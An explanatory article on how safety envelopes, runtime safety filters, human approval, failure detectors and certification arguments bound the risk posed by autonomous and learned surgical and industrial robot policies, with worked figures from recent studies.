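Kidney surgery is harder because each cut changes the tissue around the next one. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed robot that removes tumors from model kidneys, cast in hydrogel from four patients' scans. One arm lifts the tumor with a suction gripper while the other cuts under it with an electric needle, aiming for a 6-millimeter margin of healthy tissue around the tumor.

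Before each cut, the robot takes a depth image of the surface. A neural network, trained in simulation on that patient's scan, estimates where the tumor is, even when other tissue hides it. Software proposes a cut, a human supervisor approves it, and the robot carries it out. The researchers compared this method with a version that took one image at the start and assumed the tumor kept its shape and moved with the gripper. A surgeon also operated on the same models.

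| | New image before each deep cut | One image at the start | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors removed without cutting into them | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average margin of healthy tissue | 6.4 mm | 3.8 mm | 4.3 mm |
| Average duration | 12 min | 6.5 min | 3.8 min |

The robot that used a single image cut into three tumors, and the supervisor stopped its fourth attempt. CT measurements help explain the failures. Assuming that the tumor was rigid misplaced its center by 6.3 millimeters on average, more than the whole safety margin. With new images, the error was 2.1 millimeters. So the robot followed an envelope that was correct at the start of the operation but in the wrong place a few minutes later.

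New images can introduce errors. Depth cameras are unreliable at the edge of the kidney, so the software trims a few pixels from that edge in each image. When the researchers left out that step, the average error rose from 2.1 to 13.2 millimeters.

### Four interlocks

The kidney robot has four protections against a bad cut.

| Interlock | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An assistant | Makes the arms hold still, or cuts power to the electric needle |
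| Software halt | The supervisor ends the control program | Stops each arm within one control period, 2 milliseconds for one arm and 8 for the other |
| Speed limits | Always active | Keep the needle at or below 2 millimeters per second while it is cutting |
| Plan approval | The supervisor reviews each cut | Keeps the cutting arm still until the supervisor accepts the plan |

A watchdog program stops the arm 2 milliseconds after a person ends the control program, but the person takes far longer to react. Kilmer and colleagues calculate that the supervisor has about 3 seconds to respond, because the needle takes that long to cross a 6-millimeter margin. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over a car, and the needle would travel 5.4 millimeters in that time.

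The real margin was also thinner in places, averaging 2.2 millimeters at its narrowest point, which the needle could cross in 1.1 seconds. A supervisor who is already watching the needle should react faster than a driver called back from another task. But even if the supervisor reacted in 0.87 seconds, the time people needed to brake for a stop sign, the needle would travel 1.7 millimeters. The needle is slow enough that the supervisor may be able to intervene in time, but not reliably.

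Approval before each cut is the main protection, as Kilmer and colleagues also conclude. The robot made 77 cuts in the eight successful operations, and supervisors asked for a new plan 20 times. Without approval, the robot would have carried out the rejected plans, roughly one in five. Supervisors usually rejected a plan because errors in the image had produced a picture of the kidney that didn't match what they could see.

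This worked because the operation was slow enough, at about 75 seconds per cut, for the robot to wait while the supervisor looked at a plan. In a patient, waiting can leave the kidney without blood for longer, because surgeons usually clamp its blood supply while they remove the tumor. The supervisor also can't see a tumor that lies under other tissue, so a plan that matches the visible surface can still be wrong underneath. The researchers suggest using the network's uncertainty to request a new plan automatically, but that would help only when the network is uncertain about its mistakes.

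### Learned policies that operate

The kidney robot uses machine learning to find the tumor, but conventional software plans the cuts. Other research robots also learn how to move. The best known is SRT-H (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). One policy chooses the next step and puts it into words, and a second policy turns that instruction into movements. According to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*, the team trained the system on 17 hours of video of researchers removing gallbladders from animal cadavers, with captions describing each step.

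In its main test, SRT-H clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders that researchers had already taken out of animals. It succeeded on all eight without human help. Electronics360 reports that it "could perform gallbladder surgery with 100% accuracy" but took longer than a surgeon. The accuracy claim overstates the result, because the robot didn't perform a whole operation and the organs didn't bleed. Eight successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The same caution applies to the eight model kidneys.

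A surgeon can approve an instruction in words, such as "place the next clip." But that approval doesn't limit the movement that follows, so the robot would still need a spatial envelope. Kilmer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that systems like SRT-H rely on noticing and correcting mistakes, while a surgeon may learn only days later, from a pathologist, that a cut went into a tumor. By then, cancer cells may have spread. The objection is strong for tumors but weaker for a misplaced clip, which a camera can see and a robot may be able to correct.

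Yee and colleagues attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, and trained a policy to remove the appendix. The policy then controlled two robot arms on four other live rabbits and completed three of the four operations.

Besides watching, the surgeon used a key to select each phase for the policy (approaching, lifting or cutting), because the software meant to recognize these phases from video failed with the camera used in the operations. In effect, the surgeon approved each stage during the operation, and the policy determined the movements within it.

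The electric cutting tool had separate protection. It switched on only if five conditions held:

- The policy's signal to cut was above a threshold.
- The policy requested the cut twice in a row.
- The jaw of the cutting instrument was closed.
- The system was armed.
- The operator's interlock allowed it.

The first two conditions screen out a brief, mistaken signal but not a mistake the policy keeps making. None of the five conditions checks the position of the instrument's tip. A policy that had closed the jaw on the wrong tissue could meet the first three conditions, and only the people in the room could then prevent the cut. They would have to be quick, because the controller allowed the instruments to move at up to 50 millimeters per second. At that speed, an instrument crosses 6 millimeters in 0.12 seconds, while the kidney robot's needle takes 3 seconds.

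### A robot that passes instruments

A robot that never cuts can still injure a surgeon or knock an instrument out of place. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, programmed a Unitree G1 humanoid to fetch supplies and hand them over in a simulated operating room. Its protection has three layers:

- Navigation. The robot slows down as it approaches a protected area around the surgeon, and its commanded speed falls to zero at the boundary.
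- Handover. A vision-language model watches the robot and the surgeon. If it detects a risk, the robot interrupts the handover and moves away.
- Runtime supervision. A separate monitor checks for abnormal force, excessive joint speed and persistent shaking. It stops the robot and keeps it stopped until a person gives a signal to recover.

The third layer can override the other two. Its force sensing responded in 20 milliseconds on average, while the vision-language model took 4.8 seconds. The two times are measured from different events, so they aren't directly comparable. But a hand moving at half a meter per second would travel 2.4 meters in 4.8 seconds, so the model can't be relied on to prevent a sudden collision, though it may detect that a handover is going badly.

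Force sensing is fast but usually detects a collision only after it has begun. When the cameras couldn't see the hazard, the robot responded correctly in all five trials with the third layer on and in two of five with it off. Before contact, neither fast layer guards against a sudden movement by the surgeon. A simple distance sensor on the arm, like the scanners around factory robots, would be a sensible addition.

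### From models to patients

Most surgical robots used on patients copy the surgeon's hand movements, and the few that cut by themselves follow a plan the surgeon has approved. Learned policies have much less evidence behind them.

| Tested on | What the robots did |
|---|---|
| Living patients | Milled bone, removed prostate tissue with a waterjet and reshaped corneas |
| Live animals | Sutured intestine in pigs and removed the appendix in three of four rabbits |
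| Organs from dead animals | Clipped and cut in eight gallbladders |
| Artificial models | Removed kidney tumors, and resisted a person's hand near breast tumors |
| Simulated operating room | Fetched and handed over supplies |

Robots that assist a surgeon are at a similarly early stage. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of autonomous assistants, most of which guided a camera. Researchers used artificial models in 62% of the studies, simulations in 19% and tissue removed from a body in 19%. The August 2026 review of reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, cites a survey that found a few experiments in live pigs and no human trials.

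The surgeon's approval is valid only under certain conditions, and those conditions change between a model and a patient. The hydrogel kidneys didn't bleed, and their tumors hadn't grown since the scan. In a small test, Kilmer and colleagues put fake blood and surgical instruments in front of the camera. The typical scatter in the tumor's estimated position rose from 0.5 millimeters to 0.8 with blood and to 1.9 with instruments. The scatter with instruments is close to the thinnest margin the robot left around a tumor. They plan to test the robot on live pigs next.

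## How can anyone show that an envelope holds?

Nobody can test a robot in every situation it might meet, so the argument that an envelope holds usually combines a mathematical proof with evidence that the proof applies to the real machine. A typical proof shows that the robot never breaks a limit as long as six assumptions hold. If one of them is wrong, somebody can get hurt even though the proof is mathematically correct.

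### What a safety proof assumes

For the sorting arm beside the walkway, the assumptions and the evidence for them might look like this.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The motion model is correct | The arm brakes more slowly with a heavy bracket | Braking tests at full load and speed |
| Disturbances stay within a bound | A passing cart hits the arm harder than anyone expected | Measurements of the worst likely knocks, with some allowance |
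| The sensors are accurate enough | Dust on the scanner hides a visitor | Comparison with independent measurements, in dust and glare |
| Computation finishes on time | A slow cycle delays the braking command | The longest computing time on the arm's own processor |
| The fallback works | The brakes are worn | Repeated stops from the fastest speed the envelope allows |
| Every command goes through the filter | A maintenance program controls the motors directly | Inspection of the wiring and software, and attempts to get around the filter |

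*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar list for an aircraft controlled by a neural network. To support the motion model, the list includes expert review and a comparison with a more detailed simulation. For outside disturbances, it includes a table of limits backed by published standards and by specialists.

A sensor reading can be accurate but too old. Gao and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions and then issues one every 20 milliseconds. The robot carries out the first action 100 milliseconds after the camera took its picture, the second after 120 and the third after 140. An arm moving at half a meter per second travels 7 centimeters in 140 milliseconds, so a monitor that relied on the same picture would need at least that much extra margin.

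In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) tested a safety filter on an electric motor drive. The longest computing time they measured was 28.04 microseconds, well within the 150 microseconds the drive allowed per cycle. Their guarantee also requires disturbances to stay within a bound.

A fast filter may still find no acceptable command if the robot would have to brake harder than its motors allow. For machines that linear equations describe well, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* how to calculate in advance where such conflicts can't occur. Engineers also have to test the robot while the filter is correcting it. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a lag or delay in the correction can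 affect the robot's stability just when the filter starts to act.

The last assumption in the table is easy to break by accident. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, point out that even a rare bypass sets a minimum level of risk. If the policy controls the motors directly in one cycle out of 1,000, and 5% of its commands are unsafe, then an unsafe command reaches the motors in one cycle out of 20,000. At 50 hertz, that is about once every seven minutes. Skipping the check whenever the policy reports high confidence is also a bypass, and the policy can still be wrong in those cases.

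### When two situations look the same

Better sensors help with most of these problems, but Wan and colleagues prove that a filter's sensor readings limit what it can do, however it is designed. Suppose a gripper is about to close near a worker's fingers. Closing is safe if the fingers are 1 centimeter clear of the jaws, and unsafe if they are level with the edge of the jaws. A depth camera measures the gap with a typical error of 2 centimeters, so its readings are nearly the same in both situations.

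The theorem relates three numbers between 0 and 1:

- α, the risk, is the chance that the filter allows the action when it is unsafe.
- β, the lost usefulness, is the chance that the filter blocks the action when it is safe.
- δ, the distinguishability, measures how much the readings differ between the two situations. It is 0 if they follow the same pattern and 1 if they never overlap.

For every possible filter,

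α + β + δ ≥ 1

The filter allows the action with probability α in the unsafe situation. Its decision depends only on the readings, which differ by δ between the two situations, so it allows the action with probability at most α + δ in the safe one. It therefore blocks the action there with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

If the camera's errors follow a normal distribution, δ is about 0.2 for a single reading. If the owner accepts a 1% risk of closing on the fingers, the filter will then block at least 79% of safe closings. Averaging several readings reduces the error and raises δ.

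| Readings averaged | Typical error | δ | Safe closings blocked, minimum from the theorem | Safe closings blocked by the best possible filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm | 0.20 | 79% | 97% |
| 16 | 0.5 cm | 0.68 | 31% | 63% |
| 64 | 0.25 cm | 0.95 | 4% | 5% |

The last column is higher because the theorem gives only a minimum, and for this kind of noise no filter can reach that minimum at a 1% risk. Taking 64 pictures to average also requires 2.1 seconds at 30 frames per second, and the worker's fingers may move in that time. Averaging does not correct an error that is the same in every picture, such as one caused by a misaligned camera. If a box hides the fingers completely, δ is zero no matter how many pictures the camera takes.

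Wan and colleagues describe three ways out:

1. Exclude the dangerous situation at design time. A guard that keeps fingers away from the jaws leaves nothing for the camera to tell apart.
2. Allow only actions that are safe in both situations. The gripper could close slowly, with too little force to hurt anyone.
3. Use the fallback. The gripper stays open until the fingers are clearly out of the way.

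An owner can also knowingly accept a larger risk, which the theorem permits but a strict safety rule does not. The Cruise car that lost track of a pedestrian could have used the second option by staying where it was.

### Adding up the risk

The same paper contains a budget for the whole run, from the moment the robot starts until it finishes:

chance of a violation ≤ Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the robot's true state ever falls outside the range its estimator considers possible. ε is the chance, in one control cycle, that the filter allows an action that isn't safe for every state in that range, and Σ adds this up over all the cycles. η is the chance that something established before the run is wrong, such as the claim that the fallback can keep the robot safe. The budget holds for any policy, so it still holds if an owner replaces the policy.

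The middle term can make the total too large to be useful because it adds up the chance of a wrong decision over every cycle. An arm running at 50 hertz goes through 1.44 million cycles in an eight-hour shift. Even if the chance of a wrong decision is only one in a million per cycle, the sum is 1.44, and an upper bound on a probability is useless if it exceeds 1. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a filter that makes no statistical judgments of its own. It takes the range of possible states and checks by fixed rules that an action is safe for all of them, which makes ε zero. If Γ and η are then 0.1% each per shift, the total is 0.2%, or a violation in at most one shift in 500.

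Γ is easy to underestimate. Suppose a robot's state consists of 13 quantities, and engineers have a 95% interval for each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 intervals are right at once is

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

If each of the 13 intervals has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the filter would be working from a wrong range about half the time. The chance that all 13 are right can be as high as 95% if the errors tend to occur together, and it is 35% in the worst case. To get 95% for all 13 together without knowing how the errors are related, engineers have to widen each interval from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations, or by nearly half. The range must also be right in every cycle. At 50 hertz, a range that is right in 95% of cycles is wrong two or three times a second on average.

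A similar error occurs when a filter tests proposals one at a time. Suppose its test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands, and the policy tries again after each rejection. If ten unsafe proposals in a row face independent tests, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. Many planners retry like this, even though they aren't designed to defeat the filter. The remedy is to work out the whole set of allowed commands before considering any proposal, and to make sure the set contains no unsafe commands.

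### Twelve attempts at an electrical switch

A November 2026 experiment shows how well these assumptions hold on a real robot. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) put a safety filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to operate one of two neighboring wall switches without touching the other. The switches carried no current. A person steered the robot's arms through a virtual-reality headset, so the filter corrected a human operator rather than a learned policy.

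Before the attempts at each standing position, software used the robot's head camera to build a simple box model of the scene. The operator chose a target switch, and the software removed it from the list of obstacles. The filter then had to keep the tool on the robot's wrist at least 50 millimeters from the other switch and the walls. It used a control barrier function that let the remaining gap shrink by at most 35% per cycle. If the operator kept pushing at the limit, the arm returned to its starting pose and waited for the operator to recalibrate and restart it.

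The operator made six attempts from each of two standing positions. Each time, the operator worked the target switch and then deliberately steered toward the wrong one.

| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target switch operated | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Wrong switch operated | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Automatic return near the wrong switch | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Intervention rate, in eligible cycles | 8.45% | 26.78% |
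| Cycles longer than 20 milliseconds | 417 | 44 |
| Longest time the filter held the arm still | 8.74 s | 61.38 s |
| Smallest measured gap | 49.04 mm | 49.55 mm |

The two unfinished attempts were the ones where the operator changed targets, and the tool couldn't properly reach the new switch from where the robot stood. The standing position probably also explains the difference in intervention rates. The tool started 28.5 centimeters from the wrong switch in the first position and 12.3 centimeters from it in the second. One can therefore learn little about safety from an intervention rate without knowing how close the work was to the limit.

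The loop was supposed to run every 20 milliseconds, but it missed that deadline 461 times, and the slowest cycle took 36.8 milliseconds. The optimization averaged half a millisecond and never took more than 2.5, so it didn't cause the delays. The position with fewer filter interventions had far more late cycles, so the interventions didn't cause most of the delays either. Liu and colleagues conclude that 50 hertz is a nominal rate, not a guaranteed one. A proof that assumed a fresh command every 20 milliseconds would not apply to this robot.

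The 61-second hold showed that the fallback had no time limit and no way to recover by itself. The tool had moved past the edge of the box around the wrong switch, where the software could no longer work out a valid direction to keep clear, so the filter held the arm still. Because the arm didn't move, the calculation failed again in each of the next 3,069 cycles, until the operator manually requested a return.

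The envelope held for the commanded position, which never came closer than 50 millimeters, but not quite for the real arm. The arm lagged slightly behind its commands and crossed the limit by up to a millimeter at all 17 automatic returns. That hardly matters with a 50-millimeter margin, but the margin has to cover lag as well as errors in the scene model. The distances also come from that model, so they wouldn't reveal a box in the wrong place. The stronger evidence is that the operator tried to reach the wrong switch in every attempt and never touched it.

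The researchers tested an outdated map only in simulation, with a humanoid pressing a button with its finger. When they moved the panel 30 millimeters sideways, the robot still pressed the right button using the old map. When they rotated the panel by 5 degrees, the robot completed its movements but never pressed anything. With an updated map, it succeeded both times. None of the four runs involved a forbidden contact, so the old map caused a missed press but no accident. But the filter normally kept the robot 60 millimeters from the neighboring buttons, twice the distance the panel had moved, and a larger shift might have led to a forbidden contact.

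In the main simulation, all nine runs finished safely with the complete filter, compared with five without a filter. The number fell to six when the filter left out either the rules about which part of the hand could touch the button or the rules about how the finger could move. The researchers didn't repeat the real attempts without the filter.

### What a run without violations establishes

Twelve attempts without touching the wrong switch sound reassuring, but they are compatible with quite a high failure rate. If the true chance of failure per attempt is p, twelve successes in a row have a probability of (1 − p)¹². The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%:

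(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A robot that touched the wrong switch in 22% of attempts would still complete twelve attempts without an error about one time in 20. After a large number of trials, n, with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
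|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that sees one needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and run under the conditions of real use. The twelve attempts shared one robot, one pair of switches and only two scene models. If the main danger is a badly placed box in the model, the twelve attempts count as only two independent trials, and the upper bound is 78%.

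Testing alone quickly becomes impractical for rare failures. A factory safety function at performance level d must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and showing this by operation alone would take 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or about four months for 1,000 robots running day and night. Rowanhill and colleagues say a neural flight controller would need hundreds of billions of hours of testing, but the study they cite is about driving and counts miles.

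Engineers can find failures faster by testing where failures are likely. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a study of a neural network that guides a drone aircraft down the middle of a runway. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so 3 million runs would take 17 years on one computer. The researchers' software instead builds a statistical model of where the system is safe and chooses new tests near the boundary. They also found that a hand-made set of training runs covered ordinary taxiing but not an aircraft joining halfway down the runway. Tests chosen near the boundary are good at exposing weaknesses, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them because they don't represent situations in the proportions that occur on a real runway.

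### Detectors that learn to recognize failure

Since testing can't rule out failures, some researchers train a second network to detect them as they develop. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for vision-language-action models. The detector computes a failure score from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model produces while choosing a movement. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs of several tasks, and it adds less than a millisecond per decision.

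*SAFE* sets the detector's alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and use the largest as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The run therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and being interrupted by a false alarm.

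This calibration uses only successful runs, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that never raised an alarm would meet the 5% limit and miss every failure. On simulated tasks that *SAFE* had not seen in training, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is useful as a warning but too unreliable to be the last safeguard.

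The best recent results come from surgical robots. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a network to check whether camera images match what the robot's commands should produce. With a camera on the instrument, the network caught 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Four separately trained versions averaged 93.4% and 4.7%, respectively.

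The usefulness of the alarms depends on how often the robot fails. If it fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, a detector with the better figures catches nine or ten of those failures and raises about 25 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false. It is also slow, raising the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure begins. In that time, the kidney robot's needle would travel 2 millimeters, and the instruments that removed rabbits' appendixes could travel 49 millimeters.

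A detector can also become unreliable when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a real arm with clutter, new objects and different lighting. The tests used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. With one policy, *SAFE* scored 0.41, while predicting failure every time scored 0.73. The paper's own method, which adds altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration, scored 0.54. With another policy, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.75 for *SAFE* and 0.77 for predicting failure every time. The F1 score for predicting failure every time can be misleadingly high when failures are common, but a detector that can't beat it shouldn't be used to decide when a robot may continue.

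Other papers acknowledge these limits. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats even its false-alarm level as approximate because it omits a small-sample correction. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that guaranteeing that failures are caught would require data from failed runs as well as successful ones. Even then, the guarantee would cover only failures like those in the data. A learned detector, like a model that writes new limits, should only be able to add restrictions.

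### Proof, simulation, fault injection and field data

| Evidence | What it is best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Covering every state in the model, including ones nobody thought to test | Doesn't show that the model matches the robot |
| Simulation | Trying thousands of dangerous situations cheaply | Reproduces contact and motion only approximately |
| Fault injection | Checking that the monitor and fallback respond when something breaks | Covers only the faults somebody thought of |
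| Field data | Revealing surprises in real use | Takes enormous exposure to measure rare failures |

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Improves the Robot?* that people can see the true results of a robot's actions only in the real world. Engineers can measure a simulator's error by repeating some of its worst cases on the real machine. If the simulated arm stops in 20 centimeters and the real one in 23, any stopping margin based on the simulator is 3 centimeters too small.

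Fault injection means breaking something on purpose. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of their 320 failures this way, for example by opening the gripper, freezing the camera picture or drawing drops of blood over it. The other 90 happened naturally. But a deliberate fault may be easier to detect than a natural one, since a frozen picture is more obvious than a slowly fogging lens. For the sorting arm, an engineer could unplug the scanner, delay its readings or slow the processor, and check each time that the arm stops inside its cell.

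Field data can show that a system works in conditions nobody staged. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with an unconscious F-16 pilot whom the ground-collision system rescued. One rescue proves that the system can work, but estimating its failure rate also requires counting the emergencies in which it didn't. Field use can also expose a problem that no test of a single machine would find, as happened with Waymo's queue for help during the San Francisco blackout.

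Owners can learn more from field data if they record whether the envelope's assumptions hold, as well as any accidents. An arm that stops 200 times a day may never hit anyone, but every stop provides a measurement of its braking distance. If that distance grows from 13 to 15 centimeters, the owner learns that the brakes are wearing long before the arm crosses the edge of its cell.

### An argument for certifying a neural controller

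Regulators want all this evidence tied together in a form they can check. Neural controllers fit badly into existing aviation rules, which were written for software with predictable, preprogrammed behavior. According to the US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), learned functions typically don't meet all the software criteria in the military's airworthiness handbook. Programs that use them for safety-critical work may need a special architecture and a tailored set of criteria.

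Runtime assurance is the leading candidate for that architecture. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term path to certification, until engineers can prove the properties of the networks themselves. He and Schumann explain that an aviation standard, ASTM F3269, already describes such a design, in which engineers certify the monitor separately.

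Rowanhill and colleagues worked out a possible certification argument. The usual argument is that an aircraft is safe if its controller and vehicle have both been verified. Theirs adds a verified safety filter, so engineers can verify much less about the neural network. They reviewed two sections of the airworthiness handbook and found two criteria that a neural controller couldn't easily meet by the usual methods. One requires checking that the software doesn't contribute to hazards, and the other requires a plan for verifying every function.

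For both, they built a tree of claims. At the top is the claim that the aircraft stays within its safety limits even when the network issues an unsafe command. Below it are claims that every command passes through the filter and that the filter outputs only safe commands. These rest on claims that the filter is fast enough, that its control barrier functions correctly express the limits, and that it can satisfy all of them at once. At the bottom are 51 pieces of evidence, mostly mathematical analysis, simulation and expert review.

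The argument's main strength is that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim and challenge the weakest part. But it covers only hazards that the filter's limits address, so it can't show that the network won't waste fuel or fly to the wrong place. It also describes an abstract design, not a particular aircraft, and leaves out the handbook's sections on systems and control behavior. The F-16's ground-collision system is an incomplete precedent because it contains no machine learning.

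Rowanhill and colleagues recommend revising such an argument whenever someone finds a flaw. After the 61-second hold at the electrical switch, for example, an argument for that robot would need to add the claim that the arm can always get out of a hold without the operator's help, and the engineers would have to start collecting evidence for that claim.

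## What must be approved again when the learned policy changes?

An approval covers a specific combination of policy, sensors, filter, robot and envelope. If the owner changes any of these, some of the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply. The learned policy is likely to change most often, because better models appear every few months. Repeating every proof and test for each new policy could take longer than the policy stays in use. The owner can skip much of that work if the filter keeps the robot safe whatever the policy outputs, which it does only under strict conditions.

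### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example on the sorting arm | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | A new model picks up brackets faster | Task success, intervention rate, and whether the filter's assumptions still hold |
| Sensing or filter | A new scanner or a different alarm threshold | Missed detections, delays, and every limit that relies on the readings |
| Robot or tools | A longer gripper or heavier brackets | Reach, stopping distance, contact limits and the fallback |
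| Envelope | A higher speed limit | The hazards, the limits and the approval itself |

In an October 2026 paper on robots that improve themselves, Zhou and colleagues recommend selective reassessment. Engineers identify which assumptions a change has invalidated, keep the evidence that still applies, and run new trials for the claims now in doubt. Repeating every test after every update could take more robot time than is available, and the tests themselves can cause harm. One system in their survey, KnowBody, suspends any rule that depends on a revised estimate of the robot's body until it has rechecked the rule.

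A policy update can also change the sensing, so it can belong to more than one row of the table. A new policy may come with a new image encoder, the network that turns camera pictures into numbers, and the filter's person detector may use the same encoder. The new policy may also take 180 milliseconds to compute a movement where the old one took 100. At half a meter per second, the arm travels another 4 centimeters in the extra 80 milliseconds, so a monitor that relies on the same picture needs a wider margin.

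The surroundings can also change without any update. If somebody polishes the floor, a mobile robot's stopping distance grows even though every version number stays the same.

### When can the policy be replaced freely?

Wan and colleagues prove that an owner can replace the policy without a new safety argument if four conditions hold:

- In each control cycle, the filter works out a whole set of allowed commands, with a known limit on the chance that the set contains an unsafe one.
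- The robot carries out a proposal only if it is in that set. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and the policy has no other route to the motors.
- The fallback can keep the robot within its limits as long as the filter's sets have been correct so far.
- The state estimate, the rule for admitting commands and the fallback stay unchanged, and their error limits hold for any policy.

"Unsafe" here means that the command would break a limit or leave the robot in a state from which the fallback could no longer keep it within the limits. For example, if a robot with 20 centimeters left can stop from at most 0.72 meters per second, the allowed commands at that point are all approach speeds up to 0.72 meters per second. The filter can compute this set before it receives a proposal.

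The proof is short. If the set contains no unsafe command, the policy can't choose one from it, and any proposal outside the set triggers the fallback. An unsafe command can therefore get through only if the set was wrong. If the set is wrong, some policy will pick the unsafe command in it. So in any one cycle,

highest risk that any policy can cause = chance that the set contains an unsafe command

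The policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The result holds even for a hostile policy that knows the robot's true state and all the sensor errors, and if the owner switches policies mid-run. Wan and colleagues conclude that "the generator sits outside the safety case", where the generator is whatever proposes the commands.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because engineers usually measure sensor errors while a particular policy is running. Suppose the old policy always kept the gripper in the middle of the camera's view, where position errors stayed below 2 centimeters. A new policy might reach from the side, where the arm blocks the camera and errors grow to 5 centimeters. The filter's error limit would then be wrong, even though the filter hasn't changed. Wan and colleagues note that a statistical limit calibrated on the movements of one system doesn't automatically hold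 for other policies. Limits based only on the sensor's physical noise transfer better to new policies.

### Why testing one proposal at a time fails

Many filters test each proposed command separately instead of computing a set of allowed commands. The policy then affects the risk, because every retry gives an unsafe command another chance to pass. In the counterexample by Wan and colleagues, a test that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands lets at least one through in 40% of cases after ten tries and in 92% after fifty. Those figures assume independent errors and would change if the errors were correlated.

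| Proposals | Errors always occur together | Independent errors | Errors never occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

An owner might test the filter with an old policy that makes one proposal per cycle, then install a new policy that generates fifty and tries them in turn. The filter's code and its 5% error rate per proposal stay the same, but the risk of an error in each cycle could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

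A stricter test helps only if the number of attempts is limited. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten proposals, however the errors are related, each test could have at most a 0.5% chance of wrongly accepting a proposal. With fifty proposals, the limit would fall to 0.1%. If the set is worked out first, the calculation no longer depends on the number of attempts.

A policy may still help the filter by suggesting a shortlist of commands. The filter then allows only the shortlisted commands that are also in its own set. This is harmless because the shortlist can only make that set smaller.

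### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem bounds the risk of breaking the specified limits, but a replacement policy can make the robot worse in other ways. If the new policy proposes only forbidden commands, the fallback always runs and the arm sorts no brackets. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the policy determines how often the filter rejects proposals and how well the robot does its task.

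The theorem also doesn't cover harms that the envelope leaves out. A new policy might stay within the approved speeds and distances and still scratch every bracket or frighten people by swinging the arm toward them. An owner who tests only for envelope violations would miss these problems.

A bad policy can also weaken the safeguards over time. If the arm brakes 2,000 times a day under the new policy, up from 200 under the old one, its brakes will wear out sooner. The third condition then holds only if the engineers' evidence for the fallback covers that much braking. The proof also covers only one filter on the path to the motors. A robot with one filter for its arm and another for its wheels needs a separate analysis, because each filter may depend on what the other allows.

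### How policies, filters and alarms interact

The separation between policy and safeguard breaks down most easily when engineers adjust both. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. In a hypothetical example, a detector gives each run a danger score, and runs that score above 2 are dangerous. Under the old policy, scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the alarm threshold is 1.645. The new policy raises the mean score to 0.5. The operators find the extra alarms annoying and raise the threshold to 2.145.

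| Per 1,000 runs | Old policy | New policy, same threshold | New policy, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 50 | 126 | 50 |
| Dangerous runs | 23 | 67 | 67 |
| Dangerous runs without an alarm | 0 | 0 | 17 |

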